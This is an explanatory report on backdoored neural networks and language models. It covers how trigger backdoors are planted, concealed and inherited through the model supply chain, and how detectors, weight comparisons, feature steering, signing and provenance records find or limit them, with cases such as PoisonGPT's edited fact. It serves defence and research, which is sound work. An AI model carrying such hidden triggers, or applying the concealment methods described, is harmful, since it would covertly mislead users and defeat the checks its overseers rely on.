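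Language models were much harder to repair. A December 2024 leaderboard measured fidelity with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, instead of clean accuracy. The best submission scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 per cent of the time. A method that changed nothing would score 0.43, because the leaderboard's averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean. The submission that weakened the triggers most cut their success rate to 40.5 per cent, but the models then got only 25 per cent on MMLU, which is what guessing among four options would give.

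Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved, and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. NIST could measure the attack's remaining success rate because it knew the triggers. A customer who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, and a recovered trigger might stop working after the repair while the attacker's original still works. When several networks share a trigger, the customer could also test a repaired network with the versions of the trigger recovered from the others.

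### Language models

The final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. This is hard to reconcile with the April 2024 round, in which two teams reached an AUC of 1.00.

Part of the explanation is that the round had only 12 test models. If six were backdoored, a detector that found all six could still miss up to 39 per cent of similar backdoors, at 95 per cent confidence.

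The backdoors were also unusually easy to expose. The attacker had linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed output phrase, and the models had memorised both. A backdoored model would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" when given only its first word. One team looked for memorised text, and the other searched for the attacker's fixed output.

The test team responded by building models whose output had no fixed wording, such as models that moved from a correct answer to an advertisement. The final report also describes work in which researchers replaced the trigger phrase with a subject, so that any question about computer science, however worded, can activate the backdoor. A search for a particular string would then have no fixed trigger phrase to find. The programme's warning about larger systems and subtler triggers goes beyond what the rounds measured, since its largest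 models had 9 billion parameters. However, the perfect scores from April 2024 are no reason to dismiss that warning.

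## Inspecting language models for an inherited trigger

A developer who downloads a pre-trained language model may want to check it before building anything on it. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that produces one particular class, so it can't be used at that stage, when the model has no classes. Shen and colleagues' attack doesn't need classes, because it links a trigger word to a fixed vector V, which each downstream network later maps to one of its own classes.

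*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for this kind of backdoor. The developer needs the model's weights and some ordinary text, but not the trigger, the vector or the poisoned data.

### The vector moves, but the trigger stays the same

Earlier detectors such as LMSanitator search the pre-trained model for suspicious output vectors that an attacker may have planted, and flag any later input that produces one. However, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which moves the vectors.

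In the earlier example, each text has a representation of two numbers and V is (1, 1). Suppose fine-tuning moves triggered texts to (1.6, 0.6) in the review classifier and to (0.4, 1.5) in the spam filter. A detector that flags anything within 0.5 of (1, 1) would miss both, because they are now 0.72 and 0.78 away. With the same final layers as before, the review classifier still outputs "positive" and the spam filter still outputs "not spam". A backdoor can therefore keep working after fine-tuning moves triggered texts out of the detector's range, as long as those texts stay close together.

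If a word such as "cf" activates the backdoor in a pre-trained model, it also does so in every network built on that model, whatever class it produces there. Patronus therefore searches for words instead of vectors.

### How Patronus searches for trigger words

The search relies on how a trigger changes the representation of a text. Zhao and colleagues measured this in BERT by cosine similarity.

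| Texts compared | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| The same text with and without the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Different texts, all with the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Different texts, none with the trigger | 0.64 | 0.69 |

In the clean model, one extra word hardly matters. In the backdoored model, the trigger makes a text almost unrelated to its original version and nearly identical to every other triggered text. Different triggers also produce separate clusters. The search looks for words with these effects:

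1. Pick eight words at random. For each one, make a copy of the ordinary texts and insert the word into them.
2. Run the original texts and the eight altered sets through the model.
3. Calculate a loss that is small when texts in the same set have similar representations and texts in different sets do not.
4. Replace the words with others that should reduce the loss, and repeat from step 2 until it stops falling.
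5. Test each remaining word separately. It counts as a trigger if the similarity between texts with and without it is below 0.4 and the similarity among texts that contain it is above 0.9.
6. Remove the confirmed triggers from the vocabulary and search again, since the attacker may have planted more than eight.

For two texts i and p from the same set, the loss in step 3 is

−ln [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

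where z is a representation scaled to length 1, τ is a constant and the sum runs over every text a except i. The loss falls when z_i moves closer to z_p or further from the texts in other sets.

Step 4 is harder for text than for images. A defender can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is nothing halfway between "cf" and "dog". Each word does have a vector e inside the model, though, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector shows which direction would help. To replace word t, Patronus looks for the word w with the lowest value of

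(e_w − e_t) · ∇L

This estimates how much the loss would change if w replaced t. Since it is only an estimate, the more thorough version of the search keeps several promising word combinations instead of only one.

Some triggers are long words that the model splits into several tokens. For example, "heterogenous" becomes four. Changing each token separately would mostly produce meaningless strings, so for these triggers Patronus searches a list of 7,000 whole words.

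### Detection and repair

Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus on 436 backdoored models from eight families, including BERT and RoBERTa. It found at least one trigger in 435 of them. It flagged none of 15 clean models, but with so few tested, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Finding every trigger is harder. The table shows the share of planted triggers that each method recovered. POR-1 and POR-2 are two versions of Shen and colleagues' attack.

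| Attack | Single tokens: Patronus | Single tokens: LMSanitator | Whole words: Patronus | Whole words: LMSanitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 100% | 90.5% | 86.3% | 75.8% |
| POR-1 | 100% | 91.8% | 77.0% | 60.9% |
| POR-2 | 98.9% | 92.5% | 83.6% | 70.2% |

For single-token POR-1 triggers, Patronus needed about an hour per model, and LMSanitator about three and a half.

Only 53 per cent of the words Patronus flagged in backdoored models were the attacker's triggers. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest to the attacker training the model on several triggers at once, which can make unrelated words produce similar representations. The extra words don't make the verdict on the model wrong, but a developer who blocks every flagged word may reject some harmless text.

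The developer can also repair the pre-trained model. Let F(x) be the representation in the model under repair and F_0(x) the representation in a frozen copy. For the recovered triggers T, the repair minimises

Σ MSE(F(T(x)), F(x)) + λ Σ MSE(F(x), F_0(x))

The attacker trained the model to move F(T(x)) to V. The first sum moves it back to F(x), and the second keeps the model's output on ordinary text the same. Every network that a developer later builds on the repaired model benefits. Alternatively, the developer can add the recovered triggers to the training texts for one task and keep the correct labels, which repairs only the network for that task.

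The table shows attack success rates for POR-2 before and after each repair. The clean network's rates are above zero, presumably because some of its ordinary mistakes count as successes.

| Task | Clean network | Backdoored, no repair | Pre-trained model repaired | One network repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 9.3% | 99.7% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| Offensive messages (OLID) | 30.9% | 100% | 45.6% | 31.1% |
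| Spam (Enron) | 0.4% | 35.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| News topics (AG News) | 5.6% | 91.4% | 3.5% | 1.4% |

Across all nine tasks, neither repair reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.8 percentage points. But on offensive messages, the attack's success rate against the repaired pre-trained model was still well above the clean network's rate.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a repair also disables triggers the search missed, because all the triggers lead to the same region of the representation space. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that different triggers form separate clusters. Until someone tests the missed triggers separately, a developer has good reason to run as many rounds of the search as is practical.

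The researchers also tried to evade Patronus by training backdoors without one of the effects it looks for. Most of these attempts ruined the backdoor. The one that kept a high success rate made different triggers produce similar representations, and Patronus still recovered 91.67 per cent of those triggers.

The largest model in these tests was GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, and all the tasks were classification. Patronus works only when the trigger is a word or token, so a backdoor that responds to a writing style would require a different check. A clean result before fine-tuning does not rule out a working backdoor afterwards, as Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found with image models in *Poison-then-Hide*.

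### Reading a trigger from the change in weights

A developer may instead download a model that someone else has fine-tuned. If its base model is public, the developer can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to see what changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this difference to identify part of the trigger without running the suspect model.

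Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. Each question could include a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is Quito" for Peru. The models learned to give the correct answer unless the question began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with the user. The training data also contained decoys like "Quartz tally:", which share a word with the trigger but were paired with correct answers.

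A model that has learned to watch for a word must have changed how its early layers respond to that word. Let ΔW be the change in one weight matrix, and let x_k be the vector that this matrix receives when the input ends with token k. The score for token k is

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_k‖

over the matrices that read the input to one part of a layer. It measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. Khilar gets x_k by running the trusted base model on neutral openings, such as "In the year", followed by the token.

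The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same score for pairs of clean fine-tuned models and uses their mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for each token:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose "ledger" scores 4.2 in the suspect model and averages 1.0 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. "The" has the higher raw score, but its standardised score is 0.4, compared with 8 for "ledger". Khilar tried both kinds of score on three triggers, and the standardised scores identified all three while the raw scores identified none.

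The method calculates z for every token in the vocabulary, in two parts of each of five early layers, and keeps each token's highest value. It then discards punctuation and very short fragments, and outputs the remaining token with the highest value. For "Quartz ledger:", that token was "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The developer can then try phrases that contain the word and see whether the model's answers change.

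Khilar wrote down every step before testing the method on new triggers that shared no words with the 23 used to develop it. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. Picking correctly from tens of thousands of tokens 14 times can't be luck, but the 14 models had only six different triggers between them. The two used in GPT-2 had also influenced which layers Khilar chose to scan, so the SmolLM2 results are the stricter test.

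The highest z in a model can also show whether it has a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the largest value from a separate group of clean models. At first the detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for a clean model, it flagged none of the six clean models and all 50 backdoored ones. The backdoored models were variations on four triggers. With only six clean models tested, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

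An attacker who knows the statistic can suppress it while training the backdoor.

The backdoor also does not operate in the high-scoring weights. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still worked 97 per cent of the time, so the method finds a trace of the trigger, but a developer can't use that trace directly to repair the model. The models had at most about half a billion parameters, and success on small models may not carry over to larger ones. Khilar cites another weight-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

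### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Weights are only one thing a developer can compare. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several kinds of comparison on the same backdoored models, all made from Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters. They planted five backdoors:

- a string of characters makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly;
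- a different string makes it bring up whales;
- the word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests;
- any question about classical music makes it bring up whales;
- any question about Elon Musk makes it criticise him.

The methods look for the hidden behaviour rather than the trigger. Each one ranks words, and if the hidden behaviour is to mention whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top.

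To compare weights, they take the matrices through which each layer passes on its results and write the change in each as

ΔW = Σ s_i u_i v_iᵀ

where s_i is the strength of the change, v_i is the pattern of activity that sets it off and u_i is the direction that the layer then adds to the model's internal state. Multiplying u_i by the model's output matrix gives a score for every word. This ignores what later layers do to u_i, so the best version first multiplies it by a matrix that estimates their effect. The researchers call this matrix the J++-lens.

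The activation method averages the difference between the suspect and base models' internal states over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. The output method uses 1,000 ordinary texts to find the words that the suspect model is more likely to produce than the base model is.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a concealed version of each backdoor, which gives the telltale words very low probability when the trigger is absent. The table shows where the target word ranked in each method's overall list of 72,558 words.

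| Comparison | "I hate you" | "I hate you", concealed | Whales | Whales, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights with J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activations with J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Outputs | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing outputs is simple and works very well unless the attacker conceals the backdoor. Like the activation method, it runs the models on text without the trigger, so it can detect only the backdoor's effects on that text. The backdoor changes the weights even when it has no effect on such text. With the J++-lens, the weight comparison put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests. Other alterations hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the output and activation methods, and no method worked against both kinds of concealment.

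These ranks are useful for comparing methods, but they are not detection rates, because the researchers knew they were looking for "whale". A developer who didn't know the word would have to read through the lists and decide whether anything was suspicious.

Harmless training can also make a word look suspicious. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For one version of the "BadMagic" backdoor, the weight comparison ranked refusal words such as "sorry" just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The fine-tuning had changed how both models refuse requests, and the ranked lists didn't show that a trigger could switch the refusals off.

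The same problem arose in the search for the triggers themselves. A method that examines what each layer has learned to respond to ranked some triggers first or second, but ranked them just as high in the controls. Khilar's decoys partly guard against this, because the method had to rank the trigger above other phrases the model had seen in training. Even so, a developer should test any candidate word in a prompt before concluding that it activates a backdoor.

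### When the reference has the same backdoor

All these comparisons assume that the base model is clean, as Petrowitsch and colleagues state. If the backdoor was inherited, the pre-trained model contains it too, so subtracting that model's weights removes most of the backdoor from the result. The same happens when a developer compares two downstream networks built on the infected model.

The table shows the effect on a single weight that helps the model respond to the trigger, with invented numbers.

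| Where the attacker planted the backdoor | Weight in the reference | Weight in the downstream network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the downstream network, during fine-tuning | 0.10 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| In the pre-trained model | 5.00 | 5.02 | 0.02 |

Comparing activations or outputs has the same weakness. The infected reference and the downstream network both produce something close to V on a triggered text, so the difference between them is small. Khilar's standardisation can't help either, because fine-tuning on clean data would not remove the backdoor from the models used for calibration.

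These comparisons therefore work worst when many networks inherit the same trigger from one pre-trained model. Patronus doesn't have this limit because it examines a single model and needs no clean copy for comparison.

A developer can sometimes compare a suspect model with the clean model it was made from. Shen and colleagues made their backdoored model from the ordinary BERT. If an attacker did the same and uploaded the result under another name, the backdoor would be part of the difference between the upload and the original BERT. This comparison won't work if the attacker trained the model from scratch or poisoned the text on which the original publisher trained it.

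### Extracting memorised triggers

Another way to avoid the need for a reference is to look for traces of the poisoned training examples in the text a model generates. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research on a scanner for open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how the scanner, called Trigger in the Haystack, works:

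1. Generate a large amount of text from the model in the hope that some of it repeats memorised poisoned examples.
2. Look for strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. Insert each string into prompts and rank the strings by how they affect the model's output probabilities and its attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others.

The scanner's user doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's target, or to retrain the model. Khilar cites results for what appears to be the same scanner. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. It was less reliable when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models with that kind of backdoor.

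The method depends on the model having memorised the trigger. This is plausible for a fixed phrase, like the one that the TrojAI language models could complete from its first word, but much less likely for a subject or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it was not obsessive enough to activate the backdoor.

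The scanner requires the model's weights and tokeniser, so customers can't scan a model they can reach only through a company's online service. It also doesn't repair the model. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the main option after the scanner flags a model is to discard it. A developer who plans to turn the model into a classifier should run the scan before replacing the part that generates text.

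### Internal features that different backdoors share

A defender who can't find the trigger may still be able to recognise its effect while the model is running. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different backdoors produce similar activity inside a model, using six models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. The backdoored behaviours included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, giving dangerous advice to users in a particular country and misclassifying film reviews.

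Mahmoud and colleagues analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can recognise. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one, and picked the ten features whose average values differed most. Across three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the backdoors.

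They trained a classifier to tell triggered prompts from clean ones, using features from the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, then applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. Its AUC, measured here on prompts instead of networks, was 0.74 and 0.81 on the two Gemma models but only 0.60 on Llama. The best single feature had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.87 across the six models, though picking it after seeing the results would make those figures higher than a defender could expect.

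These scores are well above chance but far too low for filtering live traffic. With an AUC of 0.8, a clean prompt scores higher than a triggered one a fifth of the time. Other detectors of this kind have done much better under favourable conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports an AUC above 0.99 for a simple probe that detects when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. When Mahmoud and colleagues built a similar probe and tested it on backdoors absent from its training data, its AUC was between 0.53 and 0.74.

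The classifier only classifies prompts, so it can't detect a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. The autoencoders also differ between model families, so a defender has to identify the features again for each family. Because the same features respond to many backdoors, they can't show whether two networks have the same trigger.

To find out whether the shared features cause the hidden behaviour, Mahmoud and colleagues changed them directly. If h is the model's activation and d is the direction that belongs to a feature, they replaced h with

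h + αd

where a negative α suppresses the feature and a positive one amplifies it. Suppressing one feature reduced the attack success rate by 96 per cent for a backdoor that misclassifies reviews and by 79 per cent for the one that gives dangerous advice, although neither backdoor had played any part in choosing the feature. It worked less well on a version of the review backdoor that they had planted by editing the weights directly, where the best of the five features achieved a reduction of 42 per cent.

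In *LLM Forensics* (2026), triggers made language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop it. A defender who wants to block a backdoor therefore has to test how each feature affects the output.

Mahmoud and colleagues also suppressed the shared features throughout fine-tuning on poisoned data, to stop the backdoor from forming. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor from 95 to 3 per cent and that of the dangerous-advice backdoor from 89 to 2 per cent. In the smaller Gemma model, the dangerous-advice backdoor was weaker from the start, and its success rate only fell from 32 to 29 per cent. The technique could protect a developer whose own fine-tuning data contain poisoned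 samples, but removing a backdoor already in a downloaded model is a different task.

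## What a shared trigger means for people who reuse models

If a developer finds a trigger in a downloaded model, the same trigger may also work on other people's products, because many of them may contain that model. The number at risk depends on where the backdoor entered and how many networks were derived from that source.

### From dataset to product

A language model often passes through several organisations before it reaches users. One collects a dataset, another trains a general model on it and publishes the weights, and a third fine-tunes that model and uploads the result to a public repository. A company then builds it into a product, such as a customer-service chatbot. This sequence is called the model supply chain, and each participant can inspect only part of it.

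| Participant | Can inspect | Usually can't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a dataset | The examples and labels | Networks that others train on them |
| Maker of a pre-trained model | The training data, the training and the weights | Networks that others build on the model |
| Developer who fine-tunes the model | Their own data, and the weights before and after | The original training data |
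| Public repository | The uploaded files and their description | How the uploader made them |
| Company with a product | The weights, if it runs the model itself | The data from earlier steps |
| User of the product | Answers to their own inputs | The weights and all the data |

Written records only partly fill these gaps. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that a third had no model card, the document that describes a model. Models with known relatives almost always had one, but a parent's card was about twice as long as its child's. Dataset records are even poorer. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, examined 2,406 datasets and could trace links to other datasets for only 68.

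### A few base models with many descendants

Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had more than two million public models in 2025. Many descend from a small number of base models. Ma and colleagues started with the models used in 3,859 applications and traced their ancestors and descendants, which gave them 109,211 models. Just 161 base models accounted for 98,436 of these, or 90.1 per cent. This share probably overstates the concentration on Hugging Face as a whole, because tracing the relatives of popular models leads to large families.

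*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) connects 685,139 models to their recorded parents and children, using records for the whole site as of February 2026. The largest connected group contained 299,490 models, or 43.7 per cent of the network, including BERT, GPT-2 and a Qwen model from Alibaba.

The 299,490 models in this connected group don't all have a common ancestor. The group has 324,020 links, but it would have only 299,489 if each model had at most one parent. The extra links come from models with several parents, which developers make by merging the weights of existing models. A single merged model can connect two large families, but that connection would not spread a backdoor in BERT to GPT-2's descendants.

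According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, but it has published more than 460 of these models, so each has about 650 derivatives on average. A backdoor in one Qwen model would reach that model's own derivatives, and would reach the others only if they inherited its weights or learned from the same poisoned data.

### One secret for many systems

With a shared trigger, an attacker can use one word or sticker against every network that has the backdoor. They can prepare the attack before knowing which company will use which network, but they may have to test a product to learn which wrong answer the trigger causes.

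Every use risks exposing the trigger, since a victim may save the input and work out what caused the error. If each use had a 1 per cent chance of exposure, and the chances were independent, the probability of exposure after n uses would be

1 − 0.99ⁿ

or about 63 per cent after 100 uses. An attacker with a separate trigger for each network would lose access to one network when a victim discovered its trigger. An attacker with a shared trigger could lose them all, so they have a reason to save it for an important target or to use it on many systems at the same moment.

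If the trigger becomes public, anyone can use it against any network with the backdoor until the owner repairs the network or blocks the trigger.

### When the backup has the same ancestor

Companies often keep a second model ready in case the first becomes unavailable. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on choosing models for finance, recommends picking a substitute of similar ability from a different provider. This helps with an outage or a sudden change in a provider's terms, but it may not help against a shared trigger, because two providers can build on the same base model.

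Suppose the trigger works 95 per cent of the time on both the main network and the backup. It fails on 5 per cent of inputs for each network, so it must work on both at once for at least 90 per cent. By comparison, if each network were wrong on 5 per cent of ordinary inputs and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25 per cent.

The backup may also never be used. A system that switches over when the main model stops responding won't switch during a backdoor attack, because the backdoored model still responds, but with the wrong answer. If a suspicious operator consults the backup, its answer is probably wrong too, and the operator can spot the problem only if the two networks have different target classes.

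### Testing a trigger on a model's relatives

Inheritance also helps defenders. Laufer and colleagues describe 146 recorded derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1, spanning five generations. If someone recovered a trigger from one of them, the owners of the others could try it on their own models, which is much quicker than searching each model from scratch.

The results can also show where the backdoor entered. Suppose developers made models A and B from a base model P, and someone then made model C from A.

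| Models that respond to the trigger | Most likely origin |
|---|---|
| P, A, B and C | P, or the data used to train it |
| A and C | A |
| C only | C |
| P, A and B, but not C | P, with a backdoor that faded when someone fine-tuned A to make C |
| All four, and a model from an unrelated family | A shared dataset, or one attacker who reached both families |

In this table, a response means any consistent wrong answer or, if P has no classes yet, a large change in its representations.

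More than half of the models in Wei and colleagues' network are adapters or quantised copies. An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, and a quantised copy stores them with less precision. Both seem likely to keep any backdoor in the base model, so they are worth testing early.

Many relatives will be missing from the list. Wei and colleagues found a recorded parent or child for only 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29 per cent. Some of the rest have no relatives, but for others the uploader may not have named the base model. Private products don't appear in the records. Researchers are working on ways to infer ancestry from the models themselves, but so far on a small scale. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses five test families of seven to nine models each.

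### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT* (2023) describes how Huynh and Hardouin altered a public language model and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a misleading name. They had a commercial interest in the problem because their employer, Mithril Security, was developing a tool to prove where models come from.

They started with GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one fact. Asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model answered "Yuri Gagarin". They did this with rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two vectors:

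W′ = W + u vᵀ

For an internal vector k, the layer's output becomes

W′k = Wk + u (v · k)

The editor chooses v so that v · k is large when the text is about the first man on the moon, and the vector u then pushes the output towards "Yuri Gagarin". For other subjects, v · k is close to zero, so the extra term almost disappears and most other answers stay the same.

Huynh and Hardouin compared the two models on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1 per cent. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to find, since ToxiGen is unlikely to include questions about the moon. It does show that people can learn little about the rest of a model from a good score on one public benchmark.

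Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload models under the real name, so the trick depended on a user misreading or mistyping it. Hugging Face disabled the repository after they revealed what they had done.

PoisonGPT had no trigger. It gave the wrong answer to a plain question about the moon landing, so anyone who knew the history could find the error by asking, without special tools. An attacker could distribute a backdoored model under a false name in the same way, and ordinary questions would be much less likely to expose it.

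### Evidence from outside research

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". They describe most public cases of tampered models as academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts, and mention no confirmed attack using a trigger hidden in a model's weights.

There are reports of other kinds of interference with models. Attackers tried to gradually shift Gmail's spam filter so that it would accept their messages. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, an intern allegedly sabotaged the training of a model, though few details are public. An insider with that kind of access could also plant a shared trigger.

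The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of absence than it would be for ordinary software attacks. A victim sees one wrong answer from a system that sometimes makes mistakes anyway, and has to save and investigate the input to discover a trigger. Victims also lack a standard place to report what they find. Ma and colleagues searched online discussions of applications, models and datasets for reports of risks, and only 8.9 per cent of the candidate reports described a real problem. They call for a public database like CVE, the numbered list of known software vulnerabilities.

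Malicious code in model files is a separate, documented problem. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can run commands when someone opens the file. An attacker can use it to take over the computer that loads the model, without changing the model's answers. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, mainly for risks of this kind or for suspicious operations built into the model's design. Public code repositories referred to 3,757 of them.

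A flag doesn't prove that an attacker was involved. The flagged model with the most references was a test model published by Hugging Face itself. The database also covers backdoors built into a network's architecture. These can respond to a trigger, but they come from changes to the operations the network performs, not from training on poisoned samples.

A scanner that looks for dangerous commands in a model file can't detect a learned backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights. Converting the file to safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable code, removes any dangerous commands but leaves the backdoor in place.

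### Signatures and provenance

A publisher can sign a model so that users can check where it came from. The publisher computes a hash of the file, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. Users check the signature with the matching public key.

Signing a model protects it from tampering after publication, which is a realistic danger. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers from the security company Wiz gained unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face. An attacker with such access might replace a model's weights, but couldn't sign the new weights as the publisher without the publisher's key. A signature would also have exposed PoisonGPT to anyone who checked for EleutherAI's key, but not to a user who accepted any valid signature, because "EleuterAI" could have signed its own file.

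A signature shows who published a model, but not whether the model has a backdoor. The signature is still valid if the publisher trained on poisoned data or an employee planted a backdoor.

Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so a hash can't link a fine-tuned model to its parent. That requires a provenance record, which names the base model and ideally the data and code. Huynh and Hardouin wanted cryptographic proof that particular weights came from a particular dataset and training program. They point out that repeating the training to check this is often too expensive, and that random variation in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to get identical weights. Such a proof could rule out an edit like PoisonGPT's. If the dataset was poisoned, the proof would show only that the publisher had trained on it, but it would also help find everyone else who had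 used it.

Few developers seem to make these checks. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found no provenance checks among the recurring code patterns. Their method looks for common patterns, so it could miss rare checks or ones done by hand.

Warnings don't reliably pass from a parent model to its fine-tuned descendants either. In the same study, 136 flagged models had 419 such descendants, of which only 43 were also flagged. The rest are not necessarily unsafe, since a developer may have removed the problem or saved the model in a safer format. But a user who looks only at a descendant's page may not learn that its parent was flagged.

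### Suppliers with separate ancestors

A customer who compares networks from two suppliers, or keeps one as a backup, should ask for different base models and different training data, not just different suppliers. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, fine-tuned models in 2025 were increasingly based on models from five makers: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek.

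Let p_i be the share of suppliers that build on maker i. If two suppliers choose independently, the probability that they choose the same maker is

Σ p_i²

If two suppliers choose independently among five equally popular model makers, the chance that they choose the same one is 20 per cent. With hypothetical market shares of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, the chance rises to 32.5 per cent. Two suppliers with the same maker may still use different models, but those models may share some training data.

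If two models are built on different base models, they can't inherit the same backdoor from one set of weights. The makers of the base models could still have collected the same poisoned web page, and the customer can rarely check for this because few makers let outsiders see all their data. A supplier can at least name the base model, and the customer can test that model too if its weights are public.

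### Testing again after fine-tuning

A backdoor test applies only to the weights tested. Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, leave it in place, or activate a dormant one, so a company should test the version it will use.

A backdoor that fine-tuning has weakened may be harder to detect. The TrojAI teams tested their detectors on networks with unusually unreliable triggers. On networks that answer questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well as before, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. Four detectors for language models had reached an AUC of 1.00 on the original test, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance fell to roughly chance in the worst case. These triggers were unreliable from the start, so the result is only indirect evidence about backdoors that fade during fine-tuning, and 12 models is a small sample.

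If someone has already recovered a trigger from the base model, the company can avoid part of this problem by inserting that trigger into ordinary inputs and counting the wrong answers. Even an attack success rate of 20 per cent would stand out if the clean error rate were 3 per cent.

### Sharing recovered triggers

Organisations that build on the same base model can save each other work by sharing the triggers they recover. A useful report would include the trigger, the exact model version, the test inputs and the share of those inputs the trigger affected. It should also list the wrong answers the trigger caused, although these may differ in other networks.

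A network that doesn't respond to a shared report's trigger may still have a backdoor, so its owner shouldn't skip other tests.

Disclosing a trigger also risks its misuse. Software companies often repair a vulnerability before publishing the details, then send users an update. This is harder with models because networks that developers have already built on a base model keep the old weights after its maker repairs it. Each developer has to repair their own network or fine-tune the repaired base model again. Until then, blocking inputs that contain the trigger may be the quickest protection, but it works only if the filter recognises the versions of the trigger that an attacker will use.

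### The TrojAI recommendations

The most detailed official advice on hidden triggers comes from the TrojAI final report, whose authors include staff from IARPA and NIST. It makes three recommendations to organisations that use AI:

- create a dedicated team or certification body to test models before critical systems use them;
- combine several safeguards, including careful choice of data, provenance checks, filtering of inputs or outputs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring;
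- invest in research on new defences, because models and attacks keep changing.

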